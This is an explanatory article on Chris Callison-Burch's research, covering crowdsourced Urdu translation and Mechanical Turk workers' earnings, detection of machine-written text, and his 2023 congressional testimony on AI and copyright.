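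The same study included a small trial in which workers translated 50 sentences in each of five languages for ten cents a sentence. Many workers ignored the instructions and pasted in the output of free translation websites. Callison-Burch therefore paid a second group to run the sentences through two such websites and flag translations that looked copied. He excluded anyone whose work they flagged at least 30% of the time.

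The remaining translations from Spanish, German and Chinese had BLEU scores within the professional range. The Chinese result is suspicious, however, because only two of the eight people who translated Chinese appeared to have done so honestly, and they reported studying the language for one and two years. Google's translations of the test sentences scored higher than the professionals', probably because Google had trained its system on those sentences, so a worker who pasted in Google's output and got past the check would have looked like an expert.

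### Translating Urdu four times over

Omar Zaidan, a doctoral student of Callison-Burch's at Johns Hopkins, led a larger test. For *Crowdsourcing Translation* (Zaidan and Callison-Burch, 2011), they had Mechanical Turk workers translate 1,792 Urdu sentences for which NIST already had four professional translations. The quality of the workers' translations varied widely. Professionals had translated one headline as "Barack Obama: America Will Adopt a New Iran Strategy". One worker wrote "Barak Obam will do a new policy with Iran", and another wrote that Obama and America were weaving "new evil strategies".

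A requester can take a majority vote on simple labels, but two people rarely translate a whole sentence the same way. Zaidan and Callison-Burch collected many translations of each sentence and trained a program to choose among them.

They first paid for one translation of every sentence, at ten cents each. The results were poor, most likely because workers had again used translation software. For the next round, they showed workers the Urdu as an image, so that nobody could copy the text, and collected three more translations of each sentence. This improved the quality considerably. Altogether, 52 people contributed translations.

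Most of the translators were native Urdu speakers whose English was a second language, so the researchers hired workers in the United States to correct the English. Three people edited each translation from the second round, and one edited each from the first. Every Urdu sentence then had 14 English candidates: four original translations and ten edited versions. Five people from another group of American workers ranked each set of four original translations by fluency.

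Finally, the program scored every candidate *t* and chose the highest:

$$\text{score}(t) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{f}(t)$$

Here **f**(*t*) is a list of numbers describing the candidate and **w** gives the weight of each. Some numbers described the sentence, such as how natural its English was and how closely it resembled the other translations. (Bad translations tend not to resemble each other, because there are many ways to get a translation wrong.) Others described the worker, including country, years of speaking English and the quality of their other translations. The rest came from the rankings. The researchers set the weights using professional translations of a tenth of the sentences, and used the same professional translations to measure how good each worker was.

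| English version | BLEU × 100 |
|---|---|
| Professional translators, average | 42.4 |
| Program's choice, using all the evidence | 39.1 |
| Program's choice, using only workers' measured skill | 37.8 |
| Original that other workers ranked best | 36.6 |
| Workers' originals, average | 28.1 |
| Joshua, the Johns Hopkins translation software | 26.9 |

The program recovered most of the gap between amateurs and professionals. Zaidan and Callison-Burch described the result as within the professional range, though it was about three points below the professional average. When the program had no professional translations to learn from, its score fell to 34.9, which is a drawback for languages that have none.

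The study used BLEU for these measurements, although Callison-Burch had warned five years earlier against using it to compare unlike translations. Its results include an example of the problem. Joshua's output scored nearly as high as the average worker's translations, yet it was almost useless as a set of reference translations. When the researchers used it to score six other translation systems, the scores had almost no relation to those from professional references (r² = 0.08). The r² was 0.60 for the average worker's translations and 0.77 for the program's choices, compared with 0.81 for professional translations tested against each other in the same way. These figures are better evidence for the method than the BLEU scores, because the Urdu test set was meant for comparing systems.

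The workers' pay and Amazon's 10% fee came to less than $1,500. Professional translations of a tenth of the sentences, at an estimated 30 cents a word, would add about $1,000. The researchers concluded that crowdsourcing cost less than a tenth as much as professional work. At their prices, though, one professional translation of the whole set would cost about $10,000, four times their $2,500 total. The claim holds for a comparison with four professional translations, but the program produced only one finished version.

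The saving also depends on the language. Bloodgood and Callison-Burch (2010) reported in *Using Mechanical Turk to Build Machine Translation Evaluation Sets* that the workshop paid slightly more than eight cents a word for its 2009 test sets in European languages. At that price, a professional translation the size of the Urdu set would cost about $2,900, hardly more than the crowdsourced one. Crowdsourcing is therefore most useful where professional translators are scarce and expensive.

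Zaidan and Callison-Burch found that they could easily save money by editing only the top-ranked translation of each sentence, which lowered the score by just 0.4 points. In a larger project, published in 2012, Callison-Burch, Matt Post and Miles Osborne used Mechanical Turk to build parallel corpora for six Indian languages. They paid less than a cent a word, according to *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2014), which Callison-Burch co-wrote as a follow-up to the Urdu study. Workers translated more than half a million words of Malayalam in under a week.

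### What the workers earned

These studies reported what the work cost the requester but not how long workers spent on each task, so readers could not tell what the workers earned per hour. In 2014 Callison-Burch introduced Crowd Workers, a browser plug-in that showed Mechanical Turk workers the effective hourly pay of tasks so that they could find better ones. Kotaro Hara later led a study that used the plug-in's logs as its data, with Callison-Burch and Jeffrey Bigham of Carnegie Mellon among the co-authors.

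*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) covers 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers between September 2014 and January 2017. It calculates each worker's hourly wage by dividing their total pay by the total time between accepting and submitting tasks. The median wage was $1.77 an hour and the mean was $3.13. Only 4% of workers earned more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage.

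Some workers accept several tasks at once to reserve them, which makes each task seem to take longer than it did. Correcting for this raised the median, but only to about $2.

Requesters paid $11.58 an hour on average. This is higher than those earnings suggest because the average counts each requester once, however many tasks they posted, and much of the work came from requesters who paid little. One requester posted more than 400,000 of the tasks in the data, while thousands posted only one.

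Unpaid time also lowered earnings. Workers gave up on about 13% of tasks before submitting them, and this unpaid time made up almost a third of all the hours logged. Leaving out those hours raises average hourly pay across the whole data set by 47%. The plug-in did not record why workers gave up, but unclear instructions and broken web pages are possible reasons. Gaps between tasks, including time spent looking for work, added about 4,600 hours to the 98,000 or so that people spent on tasks they submitted. Rejected work took up only 0.7% of the hours with a known outcome, but a rejection can also disqualify a worker from future tasks.

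The sample included only people who chose to install the plug-in, and highly experienced workers may have seen no need for it. The logs also don't show whether someone was working on a task or had left it open during lunch. Translation belonged to the worst-paid category, which had a median of $1.26 an hour, but transcription tasks dominated that category, so the figure is weak evidence of what translators in particular earned.

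Hara's co-author Abi Adams-Prassl, an economist at Oxford, then used data from the platform to compare men's and women's hourly earnings. *The gender wage gap in an online labor market* (Adams-Prassl, Hara and colleagues, 2023) found that women earned 20% less per hour across two million tasks, although they chose similar tasks and had similar experience. Unequal pay for the same task is an unlikely cause, because requesters set a price per task and see only an anonymous worker ID. Women interrupted their work more often, which affected how quickly they finished tasks. In a follow-up survey, the gap was concentrated among workers with children. An earlier version, *The Gender Wage Gap on an Online Labour Market* (Adams-Prassl, 2020), attributed half of the gap to differences in how people scheduled their work. The abstract of the 2023 paper calls working patterns "a significant driver" but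 gives no share.

These findings raise the question of how much workers could earn in the low-cost studies of 2009 and 2011. At a cent a screen, a worker in the 2009 study would have had to rank five translations every five seconds to earn the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. That wage is a less suitable comparison for the Urdu translators in the 2011 study, many of whom lived in Pakistan or India. But the editors in the 2011 study had to be in the United States, and at 25 cents for ten sentences, they would have needed to correct a sentence every 12 seconds to earn the minimum wage.

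Crowdsourcing would save less if workers were paid better. For a rough estimate, suppose translating a sentence takes two minutes, editing one takes 30 seconds, and ranking a batch of 16 translations takes two minutes. At $7.25 an hour, the Urdu project would have cost about $4,700 instead of $2,500, including Amazon's fee and the professional translations. Paying for abandoned tasks as well, at the rate in Hara's data, would bring it to about $6,400. That is still less than the roughly $10,000 for one professional translation, but far more than a tenth of that price.

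## Research and public advice on large language models

In June 2021, Callison-Burch typed his first query into GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. It caused a "career existential crisis", Popp reported in *College in the age of ChatGPT*, an article in Penn's alumni magazine. Penn Engineering Online's *Meet Chris Callison-Burch, MSE-AI Online Program Director* anachronistically describes the system as a beta version of ChatGPT. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT, a refined successor to GPT-3, until November 2022.

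Two years later he explained the crisis to members of Congress at a House Judiciary Committee hearing, transcribed in *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2023). He recalled that the model could translate Russian, summarise long documents and answer questions about them, all problems he was researching. Training such a model took a data centre on Google's scale, so he wondered whether universities had anything left to contribute. He considered becoming a poet, but after training the system on 15,000 poems he decided that it wrote better poetry than he did.

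Callison-Burch told Pappas (2024), in *Chris Callison-Burch Talks Empowering Tomorrow's AI Engineers*, that he stayed in academia because he thought researchers there could adapt openly released models and reduce the harm that models cause. He had already begun studying one possible source of harm, machine-written text that passes as human writing.

### Telling machine text from human text

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a program then picks one. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues tested three ways of picking, using OpenAI's GPT-2. Unrestricted sampling can pick any word, in proportion to its probability. Top-k sampling picks from only the *k* most likely words, here 40. Nucleus sampling picks from the most likely words that together make up a set share of the probability,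 here 96%, so the number of candidates changes from word to word.

For each method, the researchers trained a detector on about 250,000 machine-written passages and the same number from web pages. They also tested people. Mechanical Turk workers did about as well as they would have by guessing, but university students who had first gone through ten examples as a group were right 71.4% of the time on passages of 192 tokens (words or pieces of words). The table breaks down the results for passages of that length.

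| How the program picked words | Detector's accuracy | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 likeliest words (top-k) | 88% | 64% |
| Likeliest 96% of probability (nucleus) | 81% | 77% |
| Any word | 79% | 71% |

Text generated with top-k sampling was the hardest for people to recognize as machine-written, but the easiest for the detector. Top-k leaves out unlikely words, which prevents odd choices that people notice but makes common words too frequent, which a program can measure. At the start of a passage, the 500 most common tokens accounted for up to 80% of top-k's choices. In human writing, it took at least 1,100 tokens to reach that share.

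The detectors also did poorly on text generated differently from their training data. One trained on top-k text was 90% accurate on other top-k text but only 44% accurate, worse than guessing, on text from unrestricted sampling.

*Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) gave people a more realistic task. Someone using a language model usually writes an opening and lets the model continue, so most of the ten-sentence passages switched from human to machine writing partway through. Players saw one sentence at a time and tried to stop at the first machine-written one. They got five points for choosing the right sentence, one fewer for each sentence they were late, and nothing for stopping early.

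The players were students in two sections of an AI course at Penn. Some discovered they could earn points by always choosing the last sentence without reading. After removing suspicious answers and balancing the data, the researchers had 21,646 judgments. Players found the exact boundary 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

One section received the same extra credit regardless of score. The other received credit in proportion to points and a detailed guide to the mistakes models make, and only this group improved with practice. In *Real or Fake Text?*, Fischler (2023) reported for Penn Callison-Burch's conclusion that people "can train themselves to recognize machine-generated texts". But the experiment can't separate the effect of the guide from that of the reward.

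The clues are also out of date. Most of the text came from GPT-2, and players did best when they looked for lapses in common sense, such as a recipe step that adds cream not listed in the ingredients. Bad grammar was the least reliable clue. Dugan warned at the time that models' errors would keep changing.

### False accusations

Companies were meanwhile selling AI-text detectors that they claimed were up to 99% accurate. Dugan, by then Callison-Burch's doctoral student, led the development of RAID, a public test for detectors described in *Detecting Machine-Generated Text* (Pappas, 2024). RAID contains more than ten million documents written by people and by nearly a dozen language models, in genres including news, recipes and blog posts. A public leaderboard ranks detectors on the same data.

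The detectors did fairly well on text copied straight from a model, but less well on altered text. They also still struggled with text from unfamiliar sources. Callison-Burch said detectors trained on ChatGPT were "mostly useless" on text from other models, such as Meta's openly released Llama, and vice versa.

False positives, human texts that a detector labels as machine-written, were another problem. In WHYY's *Can teachers spot AI writing?*, Dugan put the rate at 5% to 6%. A detector gives each text a score, and the user decides how high a score counts as machine-written. Raising this threshold reduces false positives but lets more machine text through, and detection got much worse when the researchers raised it.

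Callison-Burch pointed out that a 5% false positive rate in his class of 700 students would mean falsely accusing 35 people. That figure assumes all 700 wrote their own work. If 70 of them had used AI and the detector caught 80% of those, it would correctly flag 56 students and wrongly flag about 32 of the other 630, so more than a third of the accusations would be false. He told WHYY that he would not fully trust either human judgment or the available tools in high-stakes cases.

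### Detectors that give reasons

Ordinary AI text detectors give a score without an explanation, so a student accused on the basis of that score has little basis for contesting it. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built detectors whose decisions people can inspect.

A neural network represents text as long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. The researchers used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to turn each list **x** into a much longer list **h** in which nearly every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild the original from **h**, and its training minimises

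$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{h}\|_1$$

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt list, **x̂**. The second penalises large or numerous entries in **h**, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each entry in **h** is called a feature, and when few are active at once, each tends to respond to something recognisable, such as the word "thorough".

Next, a language model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a short description of it. To test the description, the model uses it to predict how strongly the feature responds to 50 other documents. The researchers kept features for which the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was at least 0.7. A simple classifier then weighs the remaining features, so it can list the ones that contributed most to a classification.

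The table shows how much unaltered machine text several detectors caught at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of human text. The first column of results covers text similar to the training data, and the other two cover less similar collections. Binoculars, an existing detector, was not trained on any of this data.

| Detector | Similar text | COLING test set | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural detector | 98.9% | 53.2% | 74.9% |
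| Readable version of that detector | 96.7% | 49.1% | 64.5% |
| Readable detector built from a general language model | 81.4% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| Counts of grammar and style features | 36.2% | 33.6% | 43.6% |
| Binoculars | 56.0% | 59.9% | 79.1% |

Like the neural detector itself, its readable version was weak on unfamiliar text. A general language model never trained as a detector got the best results on such text. Dugan and colleagues suspect that such models learn to represent the difference between human and machine writing during their original training.

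The readable detectors caught every machine-written academic peer review at a false-positive rate of 1%, but obvious giveaways in the data made these reviews easier to detect. A double colon after a bold heading appeared in more than 54,000 reviews by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and in only 11 by people. A sentence starting with "I" was a strong sign of a human reviewer. An auditor who can see such clues can better decide which ones a detector should use.

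The explanations are also imperfect. In an informal check, about half the descriptions matched their features almost exactly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. Someone contesting an accusation could therefore receive a reason that only roughly matches the one the detector used.

The best of these detectors now catches about 84% to 89% of unaltered machine text from unfamiliar collections, if users accept it wrongly flagging one in every 20 human texts. That may be useful for estimating how common machine text is on a website, but it is not accurate enough to find a student guilty of cheating. These figures may not hold for the newest models, since RAID dates from 2024. The study also did not test current commercial products.

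### Reasoning, scientific claims and the news

Callison-Burch has also tried to make the reasoning of language models easier to check. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Qing Lyu, Callison-Burch and colleagues had a model translate a question into a program, which a separate solver ran to get the answer. The answer therefore came from the visible steps, although the model could still mistranslate the question.

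Checking scientific claims is harder, since a claim may be new and the evidence may be scattered or contradictory. Callison-Burch is principal investigator at Penn for SciFy (Scientific Feasibility), a DARPA programme that funds automated ways of assessing whether scientific claims are feasible. His group uses large language models for this work, according to his University of Pennsylvania homepage. SciFy also helped fund the 2026 detector study.

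The group's other current projects include the Media Bias Detector, a collaboration with the Penn social scientist Duncan Watts and others, which they described in *Science Advances* in 2026. The detector uses language models to label news articles by features such as topic, tone and political leaning, so that researchers can compare publishers. Bias in what a publisher chooses to cover shows up only across many articles, so checking one article at a time can miss it. But the labels can themselves be biased, because language models pick up prejudices from their training text, a problem Callison-Burch raised with Congress in 2023.

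### Testimony on copyright

He gave that evidence on May 17, 2023, to the House subcommittee responsible for intellectual property. He disclosed in his written statement, *Understanding Generative Artificial Intelligence and Its Relationship to Copyright* (Callison-Burch, 2023), that he had composed parts of it with ChatGPT.

He explained that a model learns by predicting missing or following words in a huge collection of text. Each time the model makes an error, the training program adjusts the numbers inside it to improve its predictions. Over roughly a trillion words, the model picks up grammar, facts, opinions and some common sense. Much of this text is copyrighted, and developers gather it from the web without asking permission.

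US law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". No court had yet decided whether training a model on copyrighted works qualified, but Callison-Burch, who noted that he was not a lawyer, found the case for it compelling. He argued that training uses works to learn facts and patterns, which copyright does not protect, and produces something very different from the originals. He cited a ruling that let Google scan copyrighted books to make them searchable. At the hearing he compared a model to a teenager who learns to sing from Taylor Swift's songs. On this view, the teenager infringes copyright only by releasing an album too similar to Swift's.

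He also warned about the effects of training models without copyrighted text. Wikipedia, which anyone may reuse, made up less than 1% of a typical training collection. Books out of copyright in 2023 dated from 1927 or earlier, so a model that relied on them would learn outdated facts and prejudices. He thought that if every work needed a licence, a few large companies might manage but start-ups probably could not.

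The photographer Jeffrey Sedlik gave the strongest reply, telling the subcommittee that stock photo agencies already sold licences for AI training, so developers who took pictures without paying were undercutting an existing market. Courts consider harm to a work's market when deciding whether a use is fair. Sedlik added that the copying itself was infringement, even if a model's output looked nothing like his photographs. The composer Ashley Irwin objected to the comparison with a student, saying that young musicians learn from records, broadcasts and sheet music that earn royalties.

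Callison-Burch answered that compensation would be impractical. With a trillion words in the training data, he said, "everyone gets a check for two cents", and nobody could work out how much of an output came from Stephen King and how much from an unknown person on Reddit. This is a good argument against a compulsory scheme that pays every author, but a much weaker one against voluntary deals with photo agencies or publishers that control large collections. Later in the hearing, he accepted that a market for such licences might develop.

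He had stronger evidence about copying in models' output. In October 2021 he had given an OpenAI model the first ten words of a Harry Potter novel, and it reproduced several pages. He thought the passage had probably appeared many times in the training data. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), Katherine Lee, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and others had tested removing repeated text before training. Models trained on the cleaned data produced memorised text about ten times less often.

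Callison-Burch told Congress that OpenAI and Google had adopted measures to reduce memorisation, and that no new law was needed to make companies do so. But deduplication does not resolve Sedlik's objection, since developers still copy at least one version of each work to train the model.

His proposals partly addressed the artists' concerns. He wanted Congress to declare training on copyrighted works fair use, but also to let creators opt out through a registry at the Copyright Office. Sedlik rejected the opt-out, arguing that copyright is automatic and owners should not have to opt out. Callison-Burch acknowledged a further difficulty, that many works were already in training collections.

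He suggested another registry, of copyrighted characters such as Snoopy, which developers could use to block infringing images. He also agreed with the artists that people need protection from AI imitations of their voices and appearance. He considered such imitations perhaps the most serious problem with models' output and asked Congress to consider legislation that would still allow parody.

### Jobs, agents and risk

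Callison-Burch told the subcommittee that the arguments about copyright were ultimately about the value of work. He said the country might be on the edge of mass unemployment. He called the probability "very small", but thought the outcome would be so bad that Congress should prepare for it. In his written statement he asked whether paralegals would "go the way of lamplighters". He listed possible responses ranging from retraining to a new version of the Works Progress Administration, which created public jobs during the Great Depression.

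By April 2024 he counted his own profession among those at risk, because models could write code. In the interview with Pappas, he advised worried workers to experiment with AI and find out which of their skills it could not replace. He hoped the technology would make people more productive and creative. He also said governments had failed to regulate social media, and argued that AI would be a bigger change. He wanted regulation partly because harmful uses of a powerful model are hard to limit after its release. That concern applies most to openly released models, over which developers have the least control, yet he cited such models as a reason to stay in academia.

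He has said less about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. In 2023 he told Congress that models could use search engines and calculators, and in 2024 he described Kani, his group's software for letting a model call functions in a program. These are components of agents, but he did not discuss on either occasion how much independence agents should have.

In his testimony, Callison-Burch mentioned Microsoft researchers' suggestion that GPT-4 showed early signs of general intelligence. He called one of these signs, a basic ability to reason about what people think, "a significant milestone". He did not predict when AI would match people in all areas.

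The risks he has described most often involve people misusing AI, for example to produce misinformation, political influence campaigns, deepfakes and personalized phishing messages. Little is on record from him about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In his written testimony, he mentioned aligning models with society's values only as a way to reduce bias. He did not discuss humans losing control of AI in that testimony or in the 2024 interview.

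He has continued to speak publicly about AI. His University of Pennsylvania homepage lists a television segment on AI and the job market and a debate called "The Rise and Reckoning of AI", both from March 2026. It gives only their titles and dates, so the fullest accounts of his views on jobs and regulation remain those from 2023 and 2024.
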